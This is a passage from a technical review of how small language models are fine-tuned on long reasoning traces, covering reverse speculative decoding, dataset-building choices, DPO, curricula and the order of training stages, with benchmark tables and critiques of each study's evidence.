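Luo and colleagues attribute this to the student imitating the style of long reasoning before it can reason that way. Before fine-tuning, fewer than 5% of the Qwen models' answers to MATH-500 problems contained any reflection, such as "double-check" or a return to an earlier step. After fine-tuning on 8,000 traces, about 75% did. In the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, answers with reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without it.

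A solution with more steps gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it finishes a 10-step solution correctly 90% of the time and a 100-step solution only 37% of the time. Checking is supposed to catch these mistakes, but this requires checks that are more reliable than the steps.

To separate this from mathematical knowledge, the group wrote 400 plain arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations each. After 8,000 long traces, even Qwen2.5-7B lost 30% in accuracy, and its answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. One of the problems was

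(14 × 21 × 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60

Before training on the traces, Qwen2.5-3B solved the problem in a few lines and got the correct answer, 11,440. After training on 8,000 traces, it reached 11,250 correctly but then computed 11,250 + 50 as 11,290 instead of 11,300, which made its total 11,430. It redid the sum several times and made the same mistake each time. It then added the last three numbers together first, made a different mistake, and got 11,340. It noted that the two totals disagreed and chose 11,430. The whole answer took more than 5,000 tokens. The version trained on 64,000 traces rechecked its work nearly as much but got the sums right.

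Accumulated error is only part of what went wrong there. The model had also become worse at an addition it could do before, and its checks failed because they relied on the same faulty addition. Luo and colleagues found that length rose as accuracy fell, but they didn't vary length by itself, so their experiment doesn't show how much each problem contributes.

The score right after fine-tuning can also be a poor guide to the score after reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues went on to train three of the small Qwen models with GRPO. Models already fine-tuned on 8,000 long traces stayed below models that had skipped the long traces, while those fine-tuned on 128,000 improved faster and ended higher. Even at 0.5 billion parameters, where the long traces had lowered the score, the 128,000-trace model finished about 13% ahead of the one trained without them.

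### Tokens the student finds improbable

Some long traces may be much easier for a student model to learn from than others. Kim and colleagues propose a way to identify the easier ones. They suspect that most of the difficulty comes from a few tokens that the student would almost never generate.

A small share of tokens can account for most of the SFT loss on a trace. A token that the student gives a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, and less likely tokens add more. In the S1K-1.1 traces, Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, gives 6.7% of tokens a probability below 1%. At that rate, a 1,000-token trace would have 67 such tokens, which together would add more than 308 to the loss. If the student gave each of the other 933 tokens a probability of 90%, those would add only about 98 in total.

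Many of the improbable tokens turn out to be connecting words, the points where the teacher turns to a new approach or doubts an earlier step. Kim and colleagues' fix is to replace such tokens while the trace is being written. They call it reverse speculative decoding. In ordinary speculative decoding, a small model drafts text quickly and a large model approves or rejects each token, which saves time. Here the large model drafts and the small one approves. For each new token, the procedure is:

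1. Give both models the question and the trace so far, and get each model's probabilities for the next token.
2. Draw a token from the teacher's probabilities.
3. Keep the token if the student gives it a probability of at least 1%.
4. Otherwise discard it and draw a token from the student's probabilities.
5. Add the result to the trace and repeat until the trace ends.

Suppose the trace for Roger's tennis balls so far is "Two cans hold 6 balls." The teacher's next token is "Alternatively", but the student assigns it a probability of 0.2%, so the program discards it and samples "So" from the student instead. The teacher then continues from "So", perhaps with "5 + 6 = 11". The program would have kept a token with a student probability of 4%, even though the student would rarely produce it, so the trace can still contain text the student wouldn't have written alone.

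The teacher in the main experiment was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had itself trained on S1K-1.1. It solved 234 of the 1,000 S1K problems. With up to 16 attempts at each of those, reverse speculative decoding produced correct traces for 180. For the remaining problems, the group trained on only the first 128 tokens of a failed trace, in the hope that the opening would still teach the student how to set up a problem. The average in this table also covers AIME 2024 and AIME 2025:

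| Training traces for Qwen3-0.6B | Tokens below 1% | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.8 | 65.4 | 26.0 |
| S1K-1.1, by DeepSeek-R1 | 6.70% | 12.9 | 58.2 | 20.6 |
| 7-billion-parameter teacher alone | 2.98% | 12.3 | 58.8 | 20.3 |
| Student alone | 0.00% | 22.0 | 67.8 | 25.8 |
| Reverse decoding, 0.3% threshold | 2.02% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 24.5 |
| Reverse decoding, 1% threshold | 0.09% | 26.8 | 66.2 | 27.2 |
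| Reverse decoding, 10% threshold | 0.06% | 24.9 | 66.2 | 26.4 |

The student's own traces contain no improbable tokens, and training on them did not raise its average score. Giving the student 203 attempts per problem, to match the compute used by the new method, didn't help either. A trace apparently needs to be familiar enough for the student to follow but also contain something new.

The share of improbable tokens is a less reliable guide than Kim and colleagues suggest. The 7-billion-parameter teacher's traces had less than half as many improbable tokens as DeepSeek-R1's but did just as much damage. The gain from the best setting is also small. Its average of 27.2% is 1.3 points above the untrained model's (the paper's "4.9%" is a relative figure), and on MATH-500 the difference is four problems out of 500.

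GPQA Diamond accounts for more than half of the harm from training on S1K-1.1. The student scored 12.9% on it, far below what guessing would achieve, so it must often have failed to give an answer. On the mathematics tests, the group allowed only 8,000 tokens per answer, and a student that had learned to write overly long answers would run out of tokens there too. Some of the apparent loss of reasoning ability is probably a failure to finish answers.

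The successful students may also have done better simply because they trained on less long text, since 820 of their 1,000 examples were short openings. A revised version of the work, summarized in *Reasoning Traces Tailored for Small Models*, partly addresses this by comparing the method, now called interleaved-policy distillation, with alternatives that had similar training budgets. Qwen3-0.6B's average over seven tests rose from 24.55% to 29.72%. Discarding unsuitable traces, or leaving the improbable tokens out of the loss, helped less than replacing those tokens while the trace was being written. That makes sense if the benefit comes from the text that follows a replacement. Once "So" replaces "Alternatively", for example, the teacher has to continue a line of reasoning that the student could have started.

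### Why the traces don't transfer

If these traces were simply easier, they should help any small model. Kim and colleagues gave the traces made for Qwen3-0.6B to six other models, and for two of those they also made new traces with the model itself as the judge. These are averages over the same four tests:

| Student | Before training | S1K-1.1 | Traces made for Qwen3-0.6B | Traces made for this student |
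|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.3 | 34.7 | 34.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.1 | 45.0 | 42.0 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 | – |
| Phi-4-Mini | 18.7 | 19.3 | 21.5 | – |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 41.0 | 37.2 | 33.4 | – |

The most telling result is that Qwen3-1.7B did better after training on traces made for it, but traces made for the smaller Qwen3 model hurt it as much as the raw S1K-1.1 traces did. The questions and the teacher were the same both times, so a weak teacher can't explain the difference. Kim and colleagues conclude that how easy a trace is to learn from depends on the model. Each model learns its own probabilities in pretraining, and a phrase that is fairly likely under one model may be very unlikely under another. When the researchers compared the rewritten traces with the originals, the reasoning looked about equally complex.

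This fits most of the table, but Phi-4-Mini gained 2.8 points from traces made for a different model, which contradicts the paper's statement that the traces consistently fail to transfer. About two-thirds of Qwen3-1.7B's gain came from AIME 2024, where its score rose by 6.8 points, and most of the rest came from GPQA Diamond. Its score fell by 0.6 points on AIME 2025, a very similar exam, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

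Llama 3.2 1B's scores barely changed, even when it was trained on traces made for it. Its traces averaged 1,081 tokens, compared with 4,266 for Qwen3-0.6B, because a model that normally gives short answers rejects much of the content that makes traces long. The method can only extend behavior the student already shows. Repeating the method doesn't help either. After three rounds, each with fresh traces for the updated student, Qwen3-0.6B's average score dropped to 23.7%.

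Tailoring also takes more work than downloading a public dataset. Both models must run together to write a new set of traces for every student, and they must divide text into tokens in nearly the same way. Other groups have since tried different ways to find a middle ground between the teacher's natural output and the student's. *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) draws every token from a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026), the student writes most of the trace, and a teacher steps in only where necessary to keep it close to an expert's solution. *MI-Distillation* (2026) leaves the writing to the teacher but makes five versions of that teacher by blending the weights of a model that answers briefly with those of one that reasons at length. It then picks the traces that suit the student.

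### Choosing questions, teachers and answers

Most people who build a dataset want it to work for many student models, so their choices have to be more general. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on those choices for OpenThoughts, a project that publishes open reasoning data. In each experiment they changed one step in building the dataset, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. That model is about twice the size of the largest models this report calls small, so the results are only a guide.

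| Choice | Better option | Average | Other option | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of code question sources | 2 | 41.3 | 16 | 36.4 |
| Teacher for code questions | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 |
| Answers per science question | 16 | 36.2 | 1 | 35.0 |
| Filter for mathematics answers | Random selection | 41.6 | Check by a GPT model | 40.0 |

The source of the questions mattered most. The best and worst of 27 sources of code questions differed by 17.2 points, and adding weaker sources for variety lowered the score. Whether people or models had written the questions made little difference. In mathematics, the best machine-written source and the best human-written source performed almost equally well.

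Choosing harder questions also helped. For code, the group asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the difficulty of each question and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, they had a GPT model answer every question and kept those with the longest answers. In mathematics and code, this was 4 to 6 points better than choosing at random.

Test scores alone are a poor way to choose a teacher. As with the learnability gap, though at a larger scale, a weaker teacher can produce a better student. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scores lower than DeepSeek-R1 on several of the tests. It trails by 23 points on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, yet a student trained on its traces did better. Weaker teachers aren't always better, however. Training on traces from Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus gave an average score of only 29.0, with almost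 no correct answers on code.

Guha and colleagues found that removing wrong answers didn't help, even though nearly every recipe so far, from PaLM's traces in 2022 to Microsoft's 10 million rollouts, keeps only traces with correct answers. For each comparison, they generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter and kept 31,600. In mathematics, every filter did worse than picking at random, and in the other subjects none beat using all the answers by enough to justify the smaller dataset. One likely reason is that filtering for correctness removes more of the hard questions, which teach the most. A strong teacher's failed attempt at a hard problem may also contain mostly sound steps.

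The group then combined the winning choices and scaled up to 1.2 million examples, made from about 75,000 questions with 16 answers each. The resulting model scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. In their tests, performance was still improving as the dataset grew.

### Do students copy form or content?

If wrong answers do so little harm, the student may not be learning much from the content. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tested this with imitation traces. They first studied 17,000 successful long traces, 96.1% of which contained at least three of four kinds of turning point: noticing a mistake ("Wait"), checking ("Let me double-check"), trying something else ("What if") and pulling results together ("Now I see how").

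They then built two training sets of about 18,000 examples, both containing only correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces for one. GPT-4o, which doesn't normally reason at length, wrote the traces for the other, prompted to work in stages and use such phrases whenever it moved from one stage to the next. Students trained on GPT-4o's imitations did nearly as well as students trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and sometimes equally well. When the researchers altered the imitations to lead to wrong answers, students trained on them still scored higher than the original model.

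This agrees with Llama's success at Countdown after training on wrong solutions. But calling what the students learned "style" is misleading, since placeholder text as long as the real traces didn't help Llama. A trace in which "Let me check" is followed by a second multiplication of the numbers demonstrates a useful procedure, even if its final answer is wrong. GPT-4o's traces also contained much correct mathematics. The experiment therefore shows that a student doesn't need a teacher trained for long reasoning, but not that the content of the traces is unimportant.

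Llama 3.2 3B gained more than 31 points on MATH-500 from the DeepSeek-R1 traces, but Luo and colleagues reported that the same model's scores fell after training on 8,000 long traces. It therefore can't be a general rule that models of this size fail to learn from small sets. The choice of questions may explain some of the difference. Lippmann and Yang matched their two sets by keeping mainly questions that GPT-4o had solved within five attempts, which would have removed many of the hardest problems and, with them, many of the longest traces.

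Luo and colleagues' reflection counts suggest that copying the form of a reasoning trace helps when the student can already do the individual steps. A few thousand traces are enough to make a student check its answers, whether or not it can check them well. Llama could already do the arithmetic in Countdown, so more searching led to more solutions. On competition mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter model that can't reliably carry out the steps writes longer answers and makes more mistakes.

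### A few hard examples or very many?

Advice about SFT data now seems to conflict. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (ICML 2026) argues from a mathematical model of training that SFT works best with a small number of carefully chosen, challenging examples, and that too many can weaken useful structure from pretraining. By contrast, reinforcement learning keeps improving with more data as long as the tasks aren't too hard for the model.

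LIMO and S1K, two small datasets, helped 32-billion-parameter models but hurt Phi-4-Mini. The successful small models were trained on far more examples, with 800,000 for DeepSeek's student model and about 11 million for MobileLLM-R2.

The theory applies only if diverse pretraining has already given the model abilities that fine-tuning can activate. A 32-billion-parameter model probably meets that condition for competition mathematics, but a general-purpose model with 1 billion parameters probably doesn't and has to learn much of the mathematics from the traces. Fine-tuning such a model on a million worked solutions is closer to continued pretraining.

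The theory's experiments also differ greatly from the training of real small reasoners. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* tests its predictions with GPT-2, a model from 2019, on synthetic numerical data. Trace length hardly affected the result of SFT in those tests, but it changed scores by several points in either direction in Li and colleagues' experiments with real models, so the theory leaves out something that matters here.

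Prior knowledge also helps explain why a model's size doesn't reliably predict how well it learns from long traces. Gemma 3 1B was still 9 points below its starting score after training on 220,000 of them. MobileLLM-R1, with 950 million parameters, reached 57.8% on MATH after fine-tuning on large sets of long traces. It is almost the same size as Gemma, but Meta had chosen its pretraining text for reasoning and gave it many more traces. DeepSeek's student model was likewise already specialized in mathematics before it was trained on traces. Nobody has pretrained the same small model on different text and then fine-tuned each version on sets ranging from 8,000 traces to a million, so the separate effects of pretraining and the number of traces are unknown.

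Small training sets can be useful again for a student that already reasons fairly well, though the gains are modest. Qwen3-4B gained 1.8 points from the raw S1K-1.1 traces. *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* describes how to choose 1,000 examples that focus on the skills a student lacks, and train the student to name the skills it will use before it starts. With both changes, Qwen3-4B scored 1.6 points higher on average than with 1,000 random examples.

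Difficulty also has to be judged relative to the particular student. According to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), the useful problems are those that a model solves sometimes but not always. Many S1K problems were probably too hard for Qwen3-0.6B, since even its 7-billion-parameter teacher solved fewer than a quarter of them.

A small trial is therefore a risky way to choose data for a small model. A developer who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 long traces would see its accuracy fall and might well switch to short solutions. With 32,000 traces, the same model would have exceeded its original accuracy, and with 128,000 it would have been a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

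## What does each stage of fine-tuning add, and does the order matter?

Fine-tuning on LIMO or S1K made Phi-4-Mini worse, but Xu and colleagues at Microsoft raised its AIME 2024 score from 10.0% to 57.5% by training it in four stages. They tested the model after each stage, so their scores show how much it improved each time, but the scores are much weaker evidence that the stages are in the best order.

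### Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, stage by stage

The recipe's 10 million rollouts covered about 1.6 million questions. About 350,000 of the questions came from public datasets that already included long traces. For most of the rest, the group took only the questions from older collections, such as the 395,000 in MetaMathQA, and had DeepSeek-R1 answer them. A program checked the final answers, and GPT-4o-mini rechecked the rejected ones because such programs sometimes reject a correct answer for its format. The group also labeled each question by topic and difficulty, from elementary school to graduate level.

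Mid-training used all the correct traces and continued until scores on a validation set leveled off. SFT then reused only the problems above college level from the same data. The third stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), used questions at high-school level and above, and paired correct rollouts with the wrong ones left out of the earlier stages. Reinforcement learning came last.

| After this stage | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
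|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini, no further training | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| Mid-training | 30.0 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| SFT | 43.3 | 89.3 | 48.3 |
| DPO | 50.0 | 93.6 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.5 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

Imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, in mid-training and SFT, produced 33.3 of the 47.5 points gained on AIME. The gain from SFT is surprising because the model had already seen those problems and traces in mid-training. But SFT also used problems that were harder on average, put one example in each input instead of several, and raised the length limit from 16,000 to 20,000 tokens. Any of these changes could have helped on AIME, where good traces are long.

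The smaller gains are less certain. The group averaged three runs, which is 90 answers on AIME, and random sampling alone gives such an average a standard error of up to about 5 points. The gains of 6.7 points from DPO and 7.5 from reinforcement learning are not much larger than that. (Three runs of 30 problems can't average exactly 57.5%, so the last score probably comes from a different number of runs.) On MATH-500, which has far more problems, DPO added 4.3 points and reinforcement learning only 1.0, though by then the model had few problems left to solve.

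### How DPO uses wrong answers

SFT can only make example answers more probable. DPO also makes wrong answers less probable relative to correct ones. For a question x with a correct answer y⁺ and a wrong answer y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

Here p is the probability the model gives the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities, and p_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. Each fraction therefore measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since DPO began. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how sensitive the loss is to that difference.

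At the start, both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training makes the correct answer twice as probable and the wrong answer half as probable. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the difference is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63.

These fractions can change quickly when traces are long. If every token in a 5,000-token answer becomes 0.1% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 148 times more probable. That may be one reason the Microsoft group ran DPO for only one pass over the data, at a learning rate 20 times lower than for SFT.

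The group found that the most useful wrong answers differ only slightly from correct ones, and the formula suggests why. In the problem about Roger's tennis balls, the correct answer could be "Two cans hold 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11" and the wrong one the same sentence ending in 12. The tokens up to the equals sign are identical, so they contribute equally to both fractions and cancel, and only the final number affects the loss. If the two answers had nothing in common, the loss would also depend on differences in wording unrelated to the mistake.

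DPO has two weaknesses here. Its loss depends only on the difference between the terms for the correct and wrong answers, so it can decrease even when the correct answer becomes less probable, as long as the wrong answer's probability falls further. The group also built its pairs from rollouts collected for distillation, so the mistakes are mainly DeepSeek-R1's, and a 3.8-billion-parameter model probably makes different ones.

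Other evidence suggests that DPO mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to reason with an automated logic solver, compares models before and after DPO. At 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO versions both solved 7,213 problems at least once. Another 25 were solved only by the DPO version, and 8 only by the SFT version. The Microsoft group's AIME curves show a large rise in pass@k, but they compare the DPO model with the original Phi-4-Mini, so most of that rise could come from the two stages before DPO.

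### What one sequence of stages can't show

Each row in the Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning table starts from the model in the row above, so the 6.7-point gain after DPO is its effect on a model that had already been through mid-training and SFT. The same preference pairs might have helped more or less at another point. The table also can't show what would have happened if the computation used for DPO had gone to more reinforcement learning instead.

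Siri trained Llama 3.2 1B in the same general order, but its improvement came from different stages. Its GSM8K score rose from about 2% to 34% in mid-training, reached only 37% after SFT and preference optimization, and then rose to 72% with reinforcement learning. SFT mainly improved instruction following, tripling the model's score on IFEval, a test of obeying explicit formatting rules, from about 15% to 46%. Preference optimization lowered its GPQA Diamond score from 27% to 21%.

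The preference stage was at a disadvantage, though. DPO keeps the frozen copy in memory alongside the model being trained, so Siri had to cut the maximum input from about 24,000 tokens to 8,000 and drop the long examples. The preference pairs also came from a general dataset, whereas Microsoft's compared right and wrong answers to mathematics problems. It is therefore hard to predict what a stage will add from its type alone, because the data and the model's starting ability matter at least as much.

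*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the usual argument for the order, using a software agent as its example. Imitation comes first because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until the model can make valid attempts. Preference optimization comes second to establish good behavior and safety before reinforcement learning rewards task success. Reinforcement learning comes last because it is the most expensive and fragile stage. The argument for starting with imitation applies well to small models. But the argument for putting preference optimization second doesn't apply to Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, because its preference pairs taught correctness, which reinforcement learning also rewarded.

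The direct way to test whether order matters is to swap the stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) does this for models' opinions, comparing SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in each order. The same design would work for mathematics, but it would need five training runs where the Microsoft recipe needed one, which probably explains why most published recipes report a single sequence.

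### VibeThinker-3B: broad training, then hard problems

Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, used a similar plan for SFT. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model specialized in programming. SFT began with five passes over a broad set of mathematics, programming, science, conversation and instruction-following examples, then continued with two passes over a hard subset.

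To choose the hard subset, the Weibo group first discarded every trace shorter than 5,000 tokens. They then had VibeThinker-1.5B, their earlier and smaller model, try each problem eight times, and kept only the problems it got wrong at least six times. This selects for difficulty more strongly than following the advice to train on problems a model solves sometimes but not always. However, VibeThinker-1.5B is half the size of the model being trained, so the larger model may already have been able to solve many of these problems.

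The group also tried to keep the model's solutions varied. Strong teacher models generated several traces for each reasoning problem, and the group kept different valid ones instead of only the best. During training, they regularly saved checkpoints and measured pass@k on test sets for each domain. For each domain, they chose the checkpoint that produced the most valid solutions, even if another had a higher pass@1. They then merged the chosen checkpoints into one model.

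Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, describe the merging step in more detail for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They divided mathematics into algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, and picked the checkpoint with the highest pass@k in each. Then they averaged the weights:

M = (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄) / 4

If one parameter is 0.20 in two of the checkpoints and 0.24 in the other two, it becomes 0.22 in the merged model. Averaging the weights of unrelated models would produce nonsense, but these checkpoints come from the same training run and are still close to one another. The group reports that the merged model did very well on both pass@1 and pass@k, so variety didn't reduce its accuracy.

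VibeThinker-3B's scores on competition mathematics are close to those of much larger models, but they were measured on the finished model, after several more training stages, so they don't show how much the hard subset or the merging contributed.

### Distilling a model's own traces

Xu and colleagues at Weibo trained VibeThinker-3B with separate rounds of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. They collected traces from the checkpoint at the end of each round and used them for another round of SFT, which gave them one model with the skills of all three checkpoints. A further round of reinforcement learning then trained it to follow instructions.

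Automatic checks first removed traces with wrong answers. To choose among the rest, the group calculated each trace's average log-loss under the student model, which is the SFT loss divided by the number of tokens. A trace scores near 0 if the student would almost certainly have written every token itself, which leaves it little to learn. If the student gives every token a probability of 61%, the score is about 0.5. The group favored traces with middle to high scores, comparing each trace only with others of similar length in the same domain. They excluded very short traces and those with extreme scores, which often come from formatting errors.

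Favoring less probable traces may not contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that improbable tokens make a trace hard to learn from. The Weibo traces came from later versions of the same small model, so even the less familiar ones were probably much closer to the student's own output than DeepSeek-R1's traces were to Qwen3-0.6B's. An average can also hide very improbable tokens. A 1,000-token trace scores about 0.5 whether every token has a probability of 61% or 108 tokens have a probability of 1% and the rest have a probability of 100%.

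### Short solutions before longer traces

Neither company tested its SFT order against an alternative, but a smaller experiment comes closer to doing so. In *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on solutions to 6,445 problems from MATH. The solutions came from two 32-billion-parameter teachers with the same base model: an ordinary Qwen model that writes short solutions, and DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model.

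They collected three kinds of answers from the reasoning model. The first was its usual long trace. For the second, a "linear" trace, they blocked words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively" so that it rarely went back over its work. For the third, a "direct" solution, they prefilled its thinking section with a statement that it had finished thinking.

The two-stage curriculum began with the ordinary model's short solutions for problems at difficulty levels 1 to 4, and direct solutions for level 5, the hardest. In the second stage, the easier problems got direct solutions and the level 5 problems got linear traces. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests:

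| Training for Qwen2.5-3B | Average |
|---|---|
| One stage: short solutions from the ordinary model | 26.65 |
| One stage: direct solutions | 23.39 |
| One stage: linear traces | 21.94 |
| One stage: long traces | 20.08 |
| Two stages, ending with direct solutions only | 27.68 |
| Two stages, ending with long traces for level 5 | 27.56 |
| Two stages, ending with linear traces for level 5 | 28.38 |

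When trained in a single stage, the student did worse the longer the reasoning traces it imitated. This is another example of the learnability gap, and Luo and colleagues also found long traces harmful at this dataset size. When the traces came in the second of two stages, even the long ones left the student no worse off than training on short solutions alone.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a student should learn a solution before learning to spell out the reasoning behind it. The table supports this only weakly. Two-stage training kept about 60% of its gain over the best single stage when the second stage contained only direct solutions, and linear traces added just 0.7 points to that. The two-stage students also appear to have trained for twice as long, because each stage followed the same procedure as a single-stage run. To show that the order matters, they would have needed to reverse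 the two stages or train on all the data at once for the same total time.

### Medium problems before hard ones

*Learning What to Learn* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the amount of training more carefully. It used two very small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, both already tuned to follow instructions. Each model attempted each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems 64 times. A problem counted as simple for a model if at least 75% of its attempts were right, hard if less than 25% were right, and medium otherwise. Qwen had 1,988 hard problems and Llama had 1,185.

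A larger Qwen model wrote the solutions. The group then fine-tuned each small model on only simple, only medium or only hard problems, on a shuffled mixture of all three, or on medium problems followed by hard ones. They repeated this with five budgets, from 200,000 to 1 million tokens of solutions, giving every kind of training the same budget each time. When a set of problems ran out, the larger model wrote new solutions to old problems, so the small model didn't have to train on exact repeats.

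Averaged over the budgets, training on medium problems and then hard ones gave the best pass@8 for both models, and training on hard problems alone gave the smallest improvement. This result fits the Microsoft and Weibo recipes, which also leave the hardest material until later.

However, the shuffled mixture contained easy problems, and the medium-then-hard sequence did not. Leaving out problems that the model can already solve could account for some of the advantage. In a separate comparison on five tests, Qwen averaged 40.6% after SFT on the mixture, 41.4% after medium problems alone, and 42.1% after medium followed by hard. About half of that small improvement appeared before the model trained on any hard problems. No run started with hard problems or shuffled medium and hard problems together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of order.

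*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) compares SFT on the same mathematics data ordered from easy to hard and from hard to easy. It uses five measures of difficulty and tests a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and two larger models. The order often changed the results, but no order was best for every model and task.

### Rewriting hard traces step by step

He and colleagues' full method changes the hard traces before the student sees them. A judge model scores each step for importance, meaning how badly the argument would suffer without it, and for "jumpiness", meaning how much is missing between it and the previous steps. The third score is difficulty, which is the student's average log-loss on the step. Thresholds on the three scores decide what happens to it:

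| The step is | Operation |
|---|---|
| Important, connected and easy for the student | Keep it unchanged |
| Important but jumpy | Expand it with the missing steps |
| Important, connected but difficult | Localize it: rewrite it more simply and add a practice example for this step alone |
| Unimportant, connected and easy | Compress it |
| Unimportant, and jumpy or difficult | Drop it |

In one of the problems, Carla drank w ounces of water and 3w − 6 ounces of soda, 54 ounces in total. The teacher set up the equations, substituted one into the other, simplified, found w = 15 and checked the answer. The procedure localized the set-up, the substitution and the solution, and kept the simplification. Here, localizing left the wording unchanged and only added three practice examples, such as predicting the substitution from the question and the set-up.

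It also removed the check. The judge gave that step a low importance score because deleting the confirmation of 15 hardly weakens an argument that has already reached 15. The same will happen to most checks of correct answers. Losing these checks may not matter for grade-school problems, but it is risky for competition mathematics, where Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest that a small model needs examples of checking before reinforcement learning can make use of it.

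Rewriting the hard traces improved SFT only slightly. Qwen averaged 42.9% when trained on medium problems and then on rewritten hard traces, compared with 42.1% when the hard traces were left raw. After two rounds of the full method, which also includes reinforcement learning, the gap had grown from 0.8 to 5.7 points (49.7% versus 44.0%).

### Sending unsolved problems back to SFT

After SFT, each model tried its problems eight times, then trained with GRPO only on those it had solved at least once. If all eight answers are wrong, they all receive the same reward, and GRPO has no better answer to reinforce.

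The group turned these unsolved problems into new SFT examples. For each one, a simple formula picked a near miss, meaning a wrong answer that was reasonably long, had visible steps and ended in a readable result. The teacher then found the first error. In one problem about two rounds of an Easter egg hunt, the student had used the same letter for Emma's eggs in both rounds. The group made three examples from this error for the next round of SFT. One asked the student to identify the error, one to write the correct next step (a letter for Emma's first-round eggs only), and one to solve the whole problem, with a short solution from the teacher.

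| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.38 | 16.22 |
| GRPO only | 44.05 | 39.23 |
| SFT, then GRPO on all problems | 42.16 | 39.21 |
| SFT, then GRPO without unsolved problems | 44.15 | 41.65 |
| The same, with unsolved problems sent back to SFT | 45.27 | 43.03 |
| Two rounds of the full method | 49.69 | 48.53 |

Averaged over five tests of mathematics and logic, Qwen scored 42.16% with SFT followed by GRPO and 44.05% with GRPO alone, while Llama did equally well either way. Chance could explain some of Qwen's small gap, but there is no sign that SFT prepared either model for ordinary GRPO. Qwen's score was slightly higher after SFT, at 42.94%, than after the GRPO stage that followed. Removing the unsolved problems raised its final score only to the level of GRPO alone.

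So the final 49.69% is evidence for the full training pipeline, but it can't show that SFT should come before reinforcement learning. The GRPO-only model was trained without the filter that removes unsolved problems, without a teacher's solutions or corrections, and without a second round. A fair test would give it the same filter and the same amount of training. The starting models had also been through SFT at Alibaba and Meta, so even the "GRPO only" model had some SFT. The comparison may not apply to a base model that can't yet produce a usable answer.

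Some of the gains have little to do with reasoning. Before training, Llama scored 1.5% on LogiQA, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%, so it was clearly failing to answer in the required format. Its final score, 23.5%, is still no better than guessing.

Repeating the cycle stopped helping after two rounds. Qwen's score fell to 42.7% after a third round and 39.8% after a fourth, almost back to where it began. He and colleagues suggest that the recycled examples add noise or make the model too specialized. Each round also reuses much of the same material, since there are fewer than 7,500 grade-school problems in total.

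### Why the best SFT score can mislead

A model can also score well after SFT and still be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) used more than a million GPU hours to study this in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They fine-tuned hundreds of models on different selections of long mathematics traces, for different numbers of passes, and compared their scores on seven mathematics tests before and after GRPO training.

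Qwen3-4B was the only small model among the three base models. SFT raised its score substantially with every set of examples, but after GRPO, most sets left it worse than the base model that had skipped SFT. The more passes the model made over the same examples during SFT, the lower it scored after GRPO. The best result came from a set of 10,000 very long and 10,000 very short traces. Like Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-4B had learned much of its mathematics in pretraining and didn't need SFT before reinforcement learning.

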